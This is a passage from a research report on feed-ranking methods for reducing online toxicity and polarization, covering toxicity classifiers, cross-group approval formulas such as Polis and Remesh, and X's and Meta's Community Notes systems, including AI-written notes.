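An index of engagement fell by 0.054 standard deviations. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or about 9%, and people saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. The researchers estimated the lost advertising revenue at $440 across all participants, or about 60 cents each over six weeks, which would add up to a lot of money on a platform with hundreds of millions of users.

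Engagement might also fall because hiding posts leaves less to read, or because any departure from an engagement-based feed reduces it. Against the second explanation, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite the Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, which cut posts from like-minded sources without reducing time spent. They also ran a survey experiment with 4,120 other people that hid no posts. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, so toxicity seems to attract engagement directly.

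Some of the lost attention went to other sites. People in the treatment group spent 1.8 more minutes a day on a list of related sites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. A platform that makes the change alone may therefore bear its whole cost and lose users to competitors.

More encouragingly, the treatment group's own posts and comments became about 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter, although the extension never hid what participants themselves wrote. This fits the earlier prediction that changing a whole platform's feed would have larger effects than changing a few people's feeds. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues did not study polarization, so their results support that prediction only for toxicity.

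People often engage with posts they dislike, so lower engagement also does not mean that they were worse off. In the survey experiment, the researchers asked participants how much money they would want to read similar posts in future. There was suggestive evidence that participants wanted more for a hateful post than for a neutral one, but swearing made no significant difference. They rated the profane post as more entertaining than a milder version. A ranking that penalizes hatred and ignores swearing might therefore keep more of what users enjoy, and it would avoid the most common error of the older toxicity classifiers.

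Another option is to act on accounts instead of individual posts. Northwestern University (2026) reports an experiment on the social network Bluesky with an algorithm that limited the reach of the few extreme users who write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. Compared with an engagement-based feed, the algorithm reduced exposure to toxicity and moral outrage, and after the election users said they enjoyed Bluesky more. This does not contradict the losses on Facebook and X, which were measured in time spent. An account-level rule requires fewer judgments about single sentences, but it can penalize a person's harmless posts because of their other posts.

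### Whose posts move down

A classifier can treat political parties unequally even if nobody intends it. If one party's supporters write more hostile posts in a particular month, an accurate classifier will demote more of their posts. That isn't an error, though the party may complain of bias. The classifier would be biased if an insult aimed at Republicans got a lower score than the same insult aimed at Democrats. Designers can test for this by swapping the names of parties and leaders in a few thousand posts and comparing the scores. The test is especially important for "biased evaluation of politicized facts", because the score depends on which reading of the facts the language model treats as biased.

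In the experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues found no detectable difference in how Democrats and Republicans reacted to their new feeds, but that result does not show whether the classifier judged their posts fairly. It is also weak evidence that the reactions were equal, because only 425 participants were Republicans, or roughly 100 in each of the four groups across the two experiments.

Dialect and identity raise a similar problem. *Not Judging a User by Their Cover* (2020) found that most tweets with high Perspective toxicity scores were false alarms caused by harmless profanity. Swearing correlates with age and race, so a toxicity penalty can fall more heavily on some groups even if it doesn't use either as an input. Hartmann and colleagues describe errors with slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed, and with sentences such as "I am a gay man", which an early version of Perspective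 scored as toxic. An average accuracy figure can hide these problems. If a classifier flags 2% of one group's harmless posts and 8% of another's, the second group's harmless posts lose reach four times as often. Finding such a gap requires labels from people who know how the group talks.

Justified anger is the hardest case, and the two kinds of classifier handle it differently. In the earlier example, people who cannot vote campaign furiously for that right. A score that subtracts moral outrage will push their posts down because of the tone. The eight-attribute classifier mainly measures attitudes, so an angry demand for the vote may get no penalty points, while a courteous proposal to cancel the next election gets at least one. This is closer to conflict transformation, which allows anger but not denying opponents their rights.

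But it does not fully protect the campaign. If one party opposes giving these people the vote, they may reasonably dislike that party, distrust its supporters and refuse to compromise with it. Those attitudes could already add up to three points, and a disputed statistic would add a fourth. Posts that condemn an attack can also resemble it, which is why Perspective has labeled replies to hate speech as hateful.

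The most obvious fix would be to remove "opposition to bipartisanship" from the list, because refusing a compromise is a legitimate position in a democracy. But removing it might weaken the effect on polarization, since it was one of the three attributes that predicted colder feelings toward the other party. No experiment has yet measured how much weaker the effect would be.

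## Ranking by approval from people who usually disagree

Content-attribute ranking requires somebody to decide in advance which attitudes count against a post. With cross-group approval, readers on both sides make that judgment. Tone isn't scored, but posts by people campaigning for the right to vote will still rank low, however polite they are, if the party that opposes giving them that right dislikes the posts.

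### What follows by logic and what is a bet

Ovadya argued for this kind of ranking in *Bridging-Based Ranking* and later developed the argument with Luke Thorburn. Because people can convert attention into money, power and status, the argument goes, a ranking system influences what they write as well as what they read. If attacks on opponents get the most views, politicians and journalists who need an audience have a reason to attack. Giving the most views to posts that both sides approve of would give them a reason to write those instead.

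A score that rises with approval from both sides will, by definition, give more of a feed's few prominent places to posts with that approval, provided that such posts exist. The other expected effects depend on empirical assumptions. Writers have to notice the change and respond by writing better about politics, even though non-political posts, such as kitten videos, would win approval from both parties with less effort. Readers have to come away disliking the other side less, which is more than liking one post.

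The evidence that writers would adapt to this kind of ranking is uneven. Ovadya points out that YouTube's switch from counting views to counting watch time in 2012 encouraged people to make longer videos, so creators do respond to what a platform rewards. But making a video longer is much easier than writing about immigration in a way that both parties respect. The browser-extension trials described earlier can't test how writers would respond.

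The proposal also differs from showing people more posts from the other side, which Ovadya warns can increase polarization. The Facebook experiment by Nyhan and colleagues changed whose posts people saw. Ranking by cross-group approval might show a Democrat a post by another Democrat that many Republicans also liked.

Software can count approvals without analyzing the post's content, so the method works for video and for languages that classifiers handle badly. Ovadya also suggests that platforms might gain from it, since advertisers may prefer a calmer site and moderators would have fewer attacks to review. Meta was paying a single contractor more than $500 million a year for moderation. These business benefits are guesses, and Ovadya accepts that managers whose pay depends on short-term metrics may not pursue them.

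### The lowest rate or the product

Polis and Remesh, two platforms for large online consultations, already use cross-group approval. Participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Taiwan used Polis to inform its national policy on ride-hailing, and the United Nations used Remesh for peacebuilding in Libya.

Let a₁ be the share of the first group that approves of a statement, a₂ the share of the second group, and so on. Remesh scores the statement by its lowest approval rate:

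score = min(a₁, a₂, …)

Polis multiplies the rates, and calls the result group-aware consensus:

score = a₁ × a₂ × …

For the three invented posts near the start of this report, both formulas give the same order, with the local budget first and the attack last. The formulas can give different orders when the groups differ in size. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 100 voters, 70 in one group and 30 in the other. Two statements each have 60 approvals, spread differently across the groups.

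| | Statement 1 | Statement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals in the group of 70 | 42 | 30 |
| Approvals in the group of 30 | 18 | 30 |
| Approval rates | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.43 and 1.00 |
| Lowest rate (Remesh) | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Product (Polis) | 0.36 | 0.43 |

Remesh's formula puts statement 1 first, and Polis's puts statement 2 first. With a total of 60 approvals, the lowest rate is highest when both groups approve at the same rate. The product is proportional to the number of pairs that can be formed with one approver from each group, so for the same total it is highest when both groups supply the same number of approvers. Statement 1 has 42 × 18 = 756 such pairs, and statement 2 has 30 × 30 = 900.

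The product therefore gives the smaller group extra influence, which may be welcome if that group has usually lost. But 40 of the 70 people in the larger group don't approve of statement 2, so it would be hard to tell them that the statement represents common ground. The lowest rate is easier to explain, since a score of 0.60 means that at least 60% of every group approved. But it ignores any approval above the minimum, so a statement with rates of 0.40 and 0.90 ties with one that has 0.40 and 0.40. Blair and colleagues describe a family of averages between the lowest rate and plain overall approval, for designers who want the extra support to count.

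### One division or many

Both platforms apply their formula to a single division of the participants. On Remesh, the organizer usually names groups such as Israelis and Palestinians in advance. Polis infers the groups from the votes in three steps.

1. It fills in each missing vote with the average vote on that statement.
2. It compresses everyone's votes into a position on a two-dimensional map, so that people who vote alike sit close together.
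3. It divides the map into between two and five clusters and treats these as the groups.

Blair and colleagues object that dividing participants into clusters in only one way can miss important disagreements. Two people in the same cluster may agree about taxes but bitterly disagree about policing. The result can also depend heavily on where the software draws the boundaries. To show this, they applied Polis's method to a survey from the 2007 French presidential election, in which 2,836 voters marked every candidate they approved of. François Bayrou, a centrist, had 47% approval and drew support from across the political range, but Polis's formula ranked him 11th of 12. Because the formula multiplies the clusters' rates, a very low rate in one cluster is enough to give a low rank to a candidate whom the other clusters like.

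Their alternative divides people by their votes on each of the other statements in turn. Suppose six people vote on a bus lane and a parking charge. Four approve of the bus lane. Two approve of the parking charge, and one of those two also approves of the bus lane. To score the bus lane, the software divides people by their vote on the parking charge. Half of those who approve of the charge also approve of the bus lane, as do three-quarters of those who don't. The lower rate is 0.5, and the product of the two rates is 0.375. The software repeats the calculation for every remaining statement and averages the results.

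Blair and colleagues prove that any scoring rule has this averaging form if it meets three conditions. The rule must treat all voters alike, give the same score if every voter is duplicated, and score two combined sets of statements as the average of their separate scores, weighted by the size of each set. The third condition is the most debatable, because it gives the division over each statement equal weight. If participants submit 40 statements about parking and two about policing, parking will dominate the score. An organized group could exploit this by flooding the discussion with statements on one topic. Blair and colleagues suggest giving less weight to platitudes and off-topic statements, which again requires someone to judge content.

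In one version of the method, called pairwise disagreement, a statement's score can be interpreted as a sum over every pair of people who approve of it. Each pair adds the share of all statements on which the two voted differently. A pair who disagree on 80% of statements adds 0.8, and a pair who disagree on 10% adds 0.1. A statement therefore scores well if many people approve of it and those people disagree about most other things.

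The score rises with the square of a statement's approval rate, so it strongly favors popular statements. Blair and colleagues tried three formulas on a Polis discussion of Seattle's $15 minimum wage, with 339 voters and 54 statements, and each ranked a different statement first. The top statement under pairwise disagreement had 72% approval, and its author called the policy "a good if imperfect start" on income inequality. Averaging the lowest rates favored a statement with 63% approval, which argued that no business should pay less than a livable wage. Polis's own formula favored a warning about higher prices, with 59%. All three formulas could reasonably be said to measure common ground, but an official who read only the top statement would have gotten a different message from each.

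None of these scores shows whether a population has split into two camps or its members disagree in many different ways. A designer mainly concerned with conflict between two parties may do better with a formula that directly measures approval within each party.

### Choosing the groups

When groups are named in advance, participants can understand them and check the result. But the platform needs to know people's politics or nationality, which is sensitive information, and it has to decide what to do with people who fit none of the groups.

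Using more groups also makes the scores less reliable. If 105 people fall evenly into five political groups, each group has 21 members, and an approval rate near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. The lowest of five such measured rates will usually be below the true lowest rate, so a few votes can lower a statement's rank by chance.

Inferring the groups from votes avoids collecting labels and can reveal a divide that nobody expected. But the inferred divide may not be the one that matters, and participants can't easily see which group they are in. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X's Community Notes uses matrix factorization to place raters on the line described earlier, rather than in discrete groups.

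*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter approach, which protects every possible group by giving any coalition a veto in proportion to its size. If 30% of participants all prefer the same 70% of the possible statements to a given statement, that statement can't win. The paper's example is a language model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and insults a minority the other 1%. Even a small minority can block the insult, because its members prefer nearly everything else the model might write.

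The size of the veto depends on the set of statements considered possible, so whoever chooses the model that writes them has a lot of power. Chooi and colleagues tested the rule only on preferences that ChatGPT simulated for invented people. The tests show that the rule can be computed from a sample of voters and statements, but not that real minorities would be satisfied with the result.

When a discussion is held because of a known conflict, naming the sides in advance seems better. A general social feed covers too many conflicts for that, so inferring people's positions is more practical. In both cases, deciding which divides count is a political choice, and the kind of citizens' assembly Ovadya proposes would be well suited to making it.

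### Missing votes

In a large discussion, nobody votes on everything. Participants in the Seattle discussion cast about 16% of the possible votes, which is typical of Polis. Filling in the missing votes with averages makes people look more alike than they are, and the clusters then depend partly on those filled-in votes.

Blair and colleagues leave missing votes blank and calculate each approval rate from the votes they have. They took complete surveys from the 2002 and 2007 French elections, deleted some of the votes, and checked how well each method recovered the ranking it had produced from the complete data. When they deleted votes at random, their scores remained largely accurate, while Polis's ranking became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half the votes remained. When they imitated the way Polis chooses which statements to show people, its ranking at low voting rates was negatively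 correlated with the original.

This is a serious warning, but the test may be harder than a real discussion. Polis leaves out voters who have cast fewer than seven votes. If the test did the same, only about 15 of the 2,597 voters in the 2002 survey would have counted, because it kept a random 15% of votes on 16 candidates. The average participant in Seattle cast eight or nine votes, enough to pass the filter.

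Approval rates based on very few votes are unreliable under any formula. Polis adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary disapproval to each group's votes on a statement. If two people in a group have voted and both approve, the rate is 75% instead of 100%, so a new statement can't reach the top of the ranking on two votes.

Approval is also hard to measure on social media, because most people who didn't click "like" on a post never saw it. It has to be measured among people who saw the post, and the existing ranking determines who they are. If a feed shows a conservative post mainly to the few liberals who follow conservatives, the post's approval rate among liberals will look too high. Showing a small random sample of posts to a mixed audience would give a fairer estimate, but it would make some feeds less interesting.

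### Letting a language model vote

A feed has to place a new post before anyone has voted on it. One solution is to predict the votes. Remesh estimates missing votes by combining a language model's analysis of the statements with patterns in past votes. Another solution is to ask a language model directly. In one of their five rankings, Stray and colleagues had a model judge whether average Republicans and average Democrats would both find a post valuable.

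*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) notes that language models asked for a number tend to give ratings toward the middle of the scale. The AI agents it describes, which stand in for lawmakers, instead write a sentence about how far they agree, and the software derives a rating from that sentence.

The drift can change which post wins. Suppose one post would really get 95% approval in one party and 20% in the other, while a second would get 45% in both. Multiplying the rates puts the second post ahead, by 0.20 to 0.19. If the model moves every estimate halfway toward 50%, the first post leads by 0.25 to 0.23. This drift makes a one-sided post look more acceptable to its opponents than it is. Ranking by the lower of each post's two rates would keep the second post ahead, but its lead would shrink from 25 points to 12.5, so random errors could more easily reverse the order.

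Using a model to predict approval is also a problem in principle, because the appeal of cross-group approval is that real people from both sides accepted the post. A predicted score is a content-attribute score, with the model's representation of an average Republican as the attribute. That representation may be outdated or a caricature, and Republicans can't correct it by voting. A sensible compromise is to use predictions only to decide which new posts a mixed group of people should see first, and to replace the predictions with votes as they arrive. The platform should also check the predictions against real votes separately for each group.

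### When there is room for several statements

Cross-group approval scores each statement separately. This works for choosing one statement, but a facilitator who needs five for a report may get the same point five times. The list would then leave out the views of people who reject that point.

Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared several ways of choosing a short list of opinions, using Remesh discussions about the right to protest. Each of the six questions had 105 to 307 American participants. The researchers measured cross-group approval as the lowest approval rate among five political groups, from very liberal to very conservative.

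Some of the rules they tested come from the theory of electing committees. Under justified representation, if a list of five opinions is chosen for 100 people, any group of 20 or more who all approve of the same opinion must include at least one person who approves of something on the list. A balanced version assigns every participant to one of the chosen opinions, with nearly equal numbers for each, so that two popular opinions can't represent everyone. Hafid and colleagues added a version that also tries to avoid near-duplicate opinions.

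| Rule | Main strength | What it sacrifices |
|---|---|---|
| Most approvals | Simple to compute and explain | Leaves about as many people unrepresented as a random list, or more, and tends to repeat similar opinions |
| Cross-group approval | Finds the opinion most acceptable to every political group | Usually leaves more people unrepresented than the committee rules do |
| Diversity | Covers the widest range of opinions | Guarantees no group a place |
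| Justified representation, plain or balanced | Represents many people with very few opinions | Less agreement across political groups, and possible repetition |
| Balanced representation without near-duplicates | Best mix of representation and variety on lists of two or three | Less agreement across political groups |

"Unrepresented" here means a participant approves of nothing on the list. The differences were clearest on the two controversial questions. On the others, most people approved of something even on a random list of five, so the choice of rule mattered less.

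The results for cross-group approval need more support. The votes were mostly Remesh's predictions, which Hafid and colleagues rounded to yes or no at 50%, so a predicted 51% chance of approval counted as a full yes. They repeated the comparison with complete votes from a British citizens' assembly, and the committee rules did well again. But the public version of those data had no political labels, so they couldn't include cross-group approval. The rule against near-duplicates also used a very loose definition, under which two opinions were similar unless more than 80% of participants voted differently on them.

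Even the committee rules protect only fairly large groups. With five places, a group needs 20% of the participants to be guaranteed representation. The minority that makes up 3% of users in the earlier example would need a list of 34 places for the same guarantee. If its view has to appear on a short list, the designer must reserve a place for it.

The guarantee for groups that are large enough can take up only a few places in the list. Hafid and colleagues cite a finding from *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* that one or two well-chosen comments out of eight are typically enough for justified representation. They treat this as a weakness of the rule, since it leaves the other places unconstrained. It could be an advantage for a platform, which could represent the large groups with the first two comments and fill the rest of the list by cross-group approval.

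### Whether vague statements win

A common worry is that cross-group approval rewards vagueness. Nearly everyone can support "fair" taxes if each person decides what fair means. If vague statements rank highest, the ranking only postpones the disagreement until somebody has to write the law.

Dong, Thorburn and colleagues tested this in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026), using four Polis discussions. One was Taiwan's consultation on ride-hailing, and three were for Austria's citizens' assembly on climate, covering energy, housing, and production and consumption. Thorburn helped develop the idea of bridging-based ranking, but the team had predicted that ambiguity would help statements win support from both sides.

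To measure how ambiguous each statement was, they had a language model write dozens of concrete cases for each discussion. About 30 simulated people with different outlooks then judged whether each statement permitted or prohibited each case. If x is the average judgment that a statement permits a case, the disagreement about that case is 4x(1 − x). This equals 0 when everyone gives the same clear answer, 0.36 when 90% say yes, and 1 when opinion is evenly split. A statement's ambiguity is the average disagreement across all the cases.

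They then compared ambiguity with the lower of the two opinion groups' approval rates. They found no significant link in any of the four discussions, and no stable positive link whatever minimum number of votes they set for including a statement. They also looked at group statements written by the Habermas Machine. People were less likely to agree strongly with the more ambiguous statements and more likely to agree slightly or stay neutral, while the share who disagreed barely changed. Vague wording seems to have reduced supporters' enthusiasm without winning over opponents.

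This is useful evidence against the worry, but not enough to dismiss it. The measure of ambiguity is imprecise. In a separate check on 20 university speech policies, scores from simulated people had a rank correlation of only 0.48 with scores from real people. If the measure is equally noisy for Polis statements, a true correlation of 0.3 between ambiguity and cross-group approval would appear as about 0.14, which is easy to miss. The study is also observational, so differences in length or translation could have hidden a relationship between ambiguity and approval. In Seattle, the most popular of the three winning statements was also the least specific, which is consistent with the worry.

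The study also can't show how people would write when they have more to gain. Most people who post on Polis are citizens giving an opinion. A politician whose reach depended on approval from both parties would have a much stronger motive to find wording that offends nobody.

Triviality may be a bigger risk than vagueness. "The city should repair the potholes on Main Street" is clear and would probably win approval from every group, but it doesn't help with a dispute about immigration. A platform can reduce this risk by comparing posts only with others on the same subject.

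## Cross-group approval in use on X's Community Notes

X's Community Notes is the largest fact-checking system that relies on cross-group approval. Trivial content is less of a problem there than in a feed, because each note has to add context to a specific post. X publishes the scoring code and, after 48 hours, the notes and ratings, so outside researchers have been able to study the system in detail.

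### How X scores a note

Contributors rate a note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The software then fits a model that predicts each rating as a sum:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the general level of ratings, iᵤ is the leniency of rater u, and iₙ is the helpfulness of note n. The model infers fᵤ and fₙ, the positions of the rater and the note on a line, from the ratings alone. Their product is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side, so the model predicts higher ratings for notes from the rater's own side. In practice the line roughly follows left-right politics, with negative numbers on the left.

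Only the helpfulness term counts toward the main threshold. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026), a note qualifies for display if its helpfulness is at least 0.40 and counts as not helpful at −0.08 or below. Notes that score in between need more ratings.

In this invented example, 100 people rate each of two notes. Every left-leaning rater has a position of −1 and every right-leaning rater a position of +1. All raters are equally lenient, and the general level is 0.2.

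| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who found it helpful | 45 of 50 | 90 of 90 |
| Right-leaning raters who found it helpful | 45 of 50 | 0 of 10 |
| Share of all ratings that are helpful | 90% | 90% |
| Position of the note | 0 | −0.5 |
| Helpfulness of the note | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both camps like note A equally, so its position explains none of the approval, and its helpfulness has to account for everything above the general level (0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7). For note B, the model has to predict 1 for the left and 0 for the right. A helpfulness of 0.3 and a position of −0.5 do this, since 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0. A helpfulness of 0.3 is too low for X to show the note. The majority rule that X used before 2022 required 84% of ratings to be helpful and would have shown both notes.

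In this simplified case, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two camps' approval rates minus the general level. The number of raters in each camp doesn't matter, so ninety supporters on the left count no more than nine would at the same approval rate. But because the score is an average, rather than the lowest rate as in Remesh, strong support in one camp can make up for weak support in the other. A note that everyone on the left and 40% of the right found helpful would score 0.5 and pass.

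X limits this with extra checks. A note needs at least four helpful ratings from each side, and its position must be between −0.5 and 0.5. The note with 40% support on the right has a position of −0.3, so it could still appear. A designer who wanted majority support in both camps would need a stricter rule.

The real model also penalizes large values, to keep a few ratings from having too much influence. The penalty is five times as heavy on helpfulness as on position, so when a shared viewpoint could explain why people liked a note, the model mostly attributes the approval to that viewpoint. The penalty also pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero.

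### The switch from majority rule

X replaced the majority rule on February 28, 2022, when Community Notes was still called Birdwatch. Bertani and colleagues compared the eight months before the switch with the seven months after it. Their data cover 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors, though contributors active in both periods are counted twice.

They fitted the new model to both periods. The inferred positions of raters and notes had two clear peaks before the switch, but the peaks were less pronounced afterward. The researchers also linked pairs of contributors when one had clearly liked or disliked the other's notes. They then looked for the split into two camps that best kept positive links within each camp and negative links between them. Their alignment score compares how well that split fits with how well the best split fits after randomly shuffling the likes and dislikes. The score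 is 0 if the real split fits no better and 1 if it fits perfectly.

Alignment fell from 0.740 to 0.649, while the share of negative links rose from 0.320 to 0.390. Contributors disliked each other's notes more often, but their dislikes fit a division into two camps less closely. X's incentives may explain some of the extra negativity. New contributors have to rate notes in line with the eventual consensus before they can write any, and finding one flaw in a note is quicker than checking that its sources support it.

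To see whether the notes had improved, the researchers had ten outside evaluators judge each of 160 notes, half from each period. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.155). Because the sample included notes that X never showed, it tested whether people wrote better notes, not whether the new algorithm was better at choosing among them.

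Despite the paper's title, a before-and-after study can't establish that the algorithm reduced polarization, because other things changed at about the same time. The number of people rating notes rose from 6,155 to 12,813, and the newcomers may have been less partisan. Russia invaded Ukraine four days before the switch, which gave contributors a new subject that may have divided them differently.

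Bertani and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis with people who rated notes in both periods. The peaks still became less pronounced, though by a smaller amount, so newcomers are probably not the whole explanation. But the same people may have rated different kinds of notes after the invasion. The change was also gradual, which could mean that contributors slowly adapted to the new rule after a banner told them about it, or that the mix of contributors and subjects slowly changed. A platform could get a clearer answer by introducing the rule at different times in randomly chosen countries.

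Even that would only show how people rate notes, not whether they dislike each other less.

### Coverage and speed

Requiring agreement across camps keeps many notes from being displayed and delays others. Bertani and colleagues cite earlier findings that only about 13% of posts with at least one note ever display one, and that displayed notes appear on average 26 hours after the post. Half of a post's reposts happen within about six hours. If the remaining reposts kept halving every six hours, only about 5% would be left after 26 hours. This estimate is rough because some notes appear much sooner and some posts circulate for days, but it suggests that many corrections miss most of the audience. Columbia Journalism Review describes research in which posts with a visible note got fewer likes and retweets. It quotes one of the researchers, Martin Saveski, as saying that earlier notes have a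 better chance of reducing engagement.

Most hidden notes are undecided rather than rejected. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) counted 1.85 million notes in data from January 2025. X rated 7.9% of them helpful and 4.0% not helpful, and the other 88.1% had the status "Needs More Ratings". That label can be misleading, because a note may have hundreds of ratings and still lack agreement.

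Notes on political subjects are the least likely to be shown. *Two Fault Lines* reports that X showed about 27% of notes about scams and fraud, compared with 7% of notes about elections or immigration and 6% of those about Israel and Gaza. Some notes on contested subjects may be of lower quality, but a rule that requires agreement will also tend to leave posts uncorrected on the subjects where people disagree most.

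Some languages have a different problem, a shortage of raters. X showed 7.8% of the notes written in Greek, compared with 10.9% of all notes. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for the number of ratings each note received, so recruiting Greek-speaking raters would probably help more than lowering the threshold.

X has tried to widen coverage by letting ordinary users request notes. *Request a Note* (Chuai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 98,685 English-language posts with at least five requests. More than half received a note, but the requests seem to have prompted only a small share of those notes, and political posts were less likely to get one than other posts. In November 2025, X began piloting a new way of combining note scores after criticism that the system was slow, according to *Community Notes Public Comments to the Oversight Board* (2025).

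A feed could not use the same rule alone, because it can't hide every undecided post the way X hides undecided notes. It could instead raise a post's ranking later, once approval from both sides is confirmed.

### Notes that disappear

A displayed note can also lose its status when new ratings come in. In *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026) followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024 and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Notes were more likely to disappear if the post was about politics or health, or if it came from a verified account or one with many followers.

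Displaying a note increased the number of ratings by 39% and made them more partisan. Raters who had usually agreed with the note's author rated it more favorably, and those who had usually disagreed rated it less favorably. This second group supplied only 7.9% of the ratings in the four hours before and after display. But when the researchers reran the algorithm without that group's ratings, scores rose more for notes that had disappeared than for notes that had stayed.

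Chuai and colleagues conclude that partisan or strategic rating explains the disappearances better than poor note quality does. They point out that the author's usual opponents turned against notes citing high-quality sources. The rerun is weaker evidence, because leaving out a note's critics will usually raise its score, and the algorithm is meant to take those critics' ratings into account. Some notes would disappear even if nobody rated strategically. X displays a note when its score crosses the threshold, and a score based on few ratings is partly luck, so some notes will cross it by chance and fall back later. Asking independent fact-checkers to compare the notes that disappeared with the notes that stayed would be a better test.

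X now gives provisionally helpful notes a stabilization period to collect more ratings, and it locks a note's status after two weeks. With a longer wait, fewer notes should disappear, but misleading posts have more time to spread uncorrected.

### Whether one axis is enough

X limited its model to a single axis partly because a more complicated model could have overfitted the ratings of a small group of contributors. *Two Fault Lines* tested whether this limit still makes sense by fitting models with more axes to X's public data and checking how well they predicted ratings left out of the fit. A second axis reduced prediction error by 6.0%, while a third reduced it by only another 0.3%.

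The paper interprets the second axis as trust in institutions, because notes about COVID-19 and the war in Ukraine are the furthest out on it. Two conservatives might agree about taxes but disagree about whether a public health agency is a reliable source. This interpretation is plausible but uncertain, because nobody measured the raters' trust directly and part of the axis may reflect region or language.

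X is much less likely to show notes that divide people on the second axis. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X showed 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second axis and 11.7% of those that caused the most. The one-axis model is not necessarily hiding good notes by mistake, because the notes that divided people on the second axis also had low helpfulness scores in the two-axis model. Adding an axis without changing the rule would therefore not publish those notes.

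With a second axis, X would also know when people at one end of it find a note helpful. X could then require agreement across both divides, which would publish even fewer notes, or accept agreement across either one, which would publish more, including some that most skeptics of institutions reject. Selvam and colleagues also warn that extra axes may pick up differences in taste, such as whether people like humor in a note. Agreement between people with different tastes would be little evidence that a note is useful to both parties.

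### Coordinated rating

When a platform promotes items that both sides approve of, people have a reason to fake that approval. In simulations with past data, Selvam and colleagues found that a small number of coordinated ratings could have pushed up to 10.7% of notes with below-median scores over the threshold. Raters could exploit the same weakness to hide a helpful note.

These figures describe only the core formula, without the other safeguards that X runs, so they are not an estimate of how often manipulation succeeds. The simulations also ignored the extra ratings that a displayed note attracts, which might remove a bad one. Four of the seven researchers work on Community Notes at X, and the company added a new defense before they published. Besides requiring helpful ratings from both sides, X now has these defenses:

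- It looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and can discard their ratings.
- It recalculates scores without the most active 0.1% of raters, and a note that then scores too low has to collect more ratings.
- It recalculates scores using only ratings that X solicited from contributors, and blocks a note if the result differs too much from its ordinary score.

Only the last of these is new, and it is the most useful for other approval-based rankings. A group can organize its members to rate a particular post, but it has much less control over whom the platform asks to rate it. The random samples suggested earlier for measuring approval fairly would therefore also make a feed harder to manipulate.

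### AI-written notes

Since July 2025, X has let people submit notes written by AI. X makes a post available to these AI writers once enough users have flagged it as potentially misleading. Their notes are labeled and need the same approval from human raters as any other note. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* describes a newer format in which a contributor requests a note, an AI drafts it, and people refine it.

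AI writers quickly came to produce a large share of notes. They wrote an average of 11% of helpful notes in December 2025 and about 18% in early January, according to Indicator's *Grok, is this true?* Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes* reports that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

Two studies seem to disagree about how good AI-written notes are. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that 18.0% of the 31,464 notes that AI accounts wrote between September 2025 and March 2026 reached helpful status, more than double the rate for human notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer for three months and compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X displayed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human ones.

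The choice of posts probably explains much of the difference. Human notes on the posts in Li and Bakker's study did about twice as well as human notes in general, which suggests that posts flagged by many users are easier to correct or attract more raters. R Street's comparison doesn't adjust for this. Li and Bakker's comparison, on the other hand, puts AI notes at a disadvantage, because AI writers have to wait for the flags. The median AI note received 22 ratings, compared with 51 for human notes, and the algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

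When Li and Bakker counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes had a slightly higher average helpfulness (0.21 compared with 0.18). Raters tended to describe them as more neutral and better sourced. This gives some support to the idea that writers, or at least AI writers, can adapt to cross-group approval. But on the scale from 0 to 1, centrist and left-leaning raters scored AI notes about 0.10 higher, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher.

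The system still depends on people to rate the notes, and fewer may be doing so. Indicator reports research finding that requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell in the three months after the launch of Grok, X's chatbot. The timing doesn't prove Grok caused the decline. If the decline continues, X could have more AI-written notes than its raters can judge.

### Meta's version

Meta uses the same kind of model on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Community Notes*, a page updated in September 2026, says that a note appears only if people who have disagreed in past ratings agree that it is helpful. Raters choose between "helpful" and "not helpful", and their ratings start to count after they have submitted ten. A published note can disappear and reappear for two weeks before its status locks. The note does not itself reduce the post's reach, so any effect on the post's spread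 must come from people reading the note.

Meta has replaced its professional fact-checking program in the United States with Community Notes. It is now testing the system in 16 Latin American countries, where it plans to start publishing notes and phase out fact-checkers once it is confident the system works. Its Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, has urged the company to keep professional fact-checking alongside the notes, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The coverage figures from X support that advice, because agreement across camps is hardest to get on political posts.

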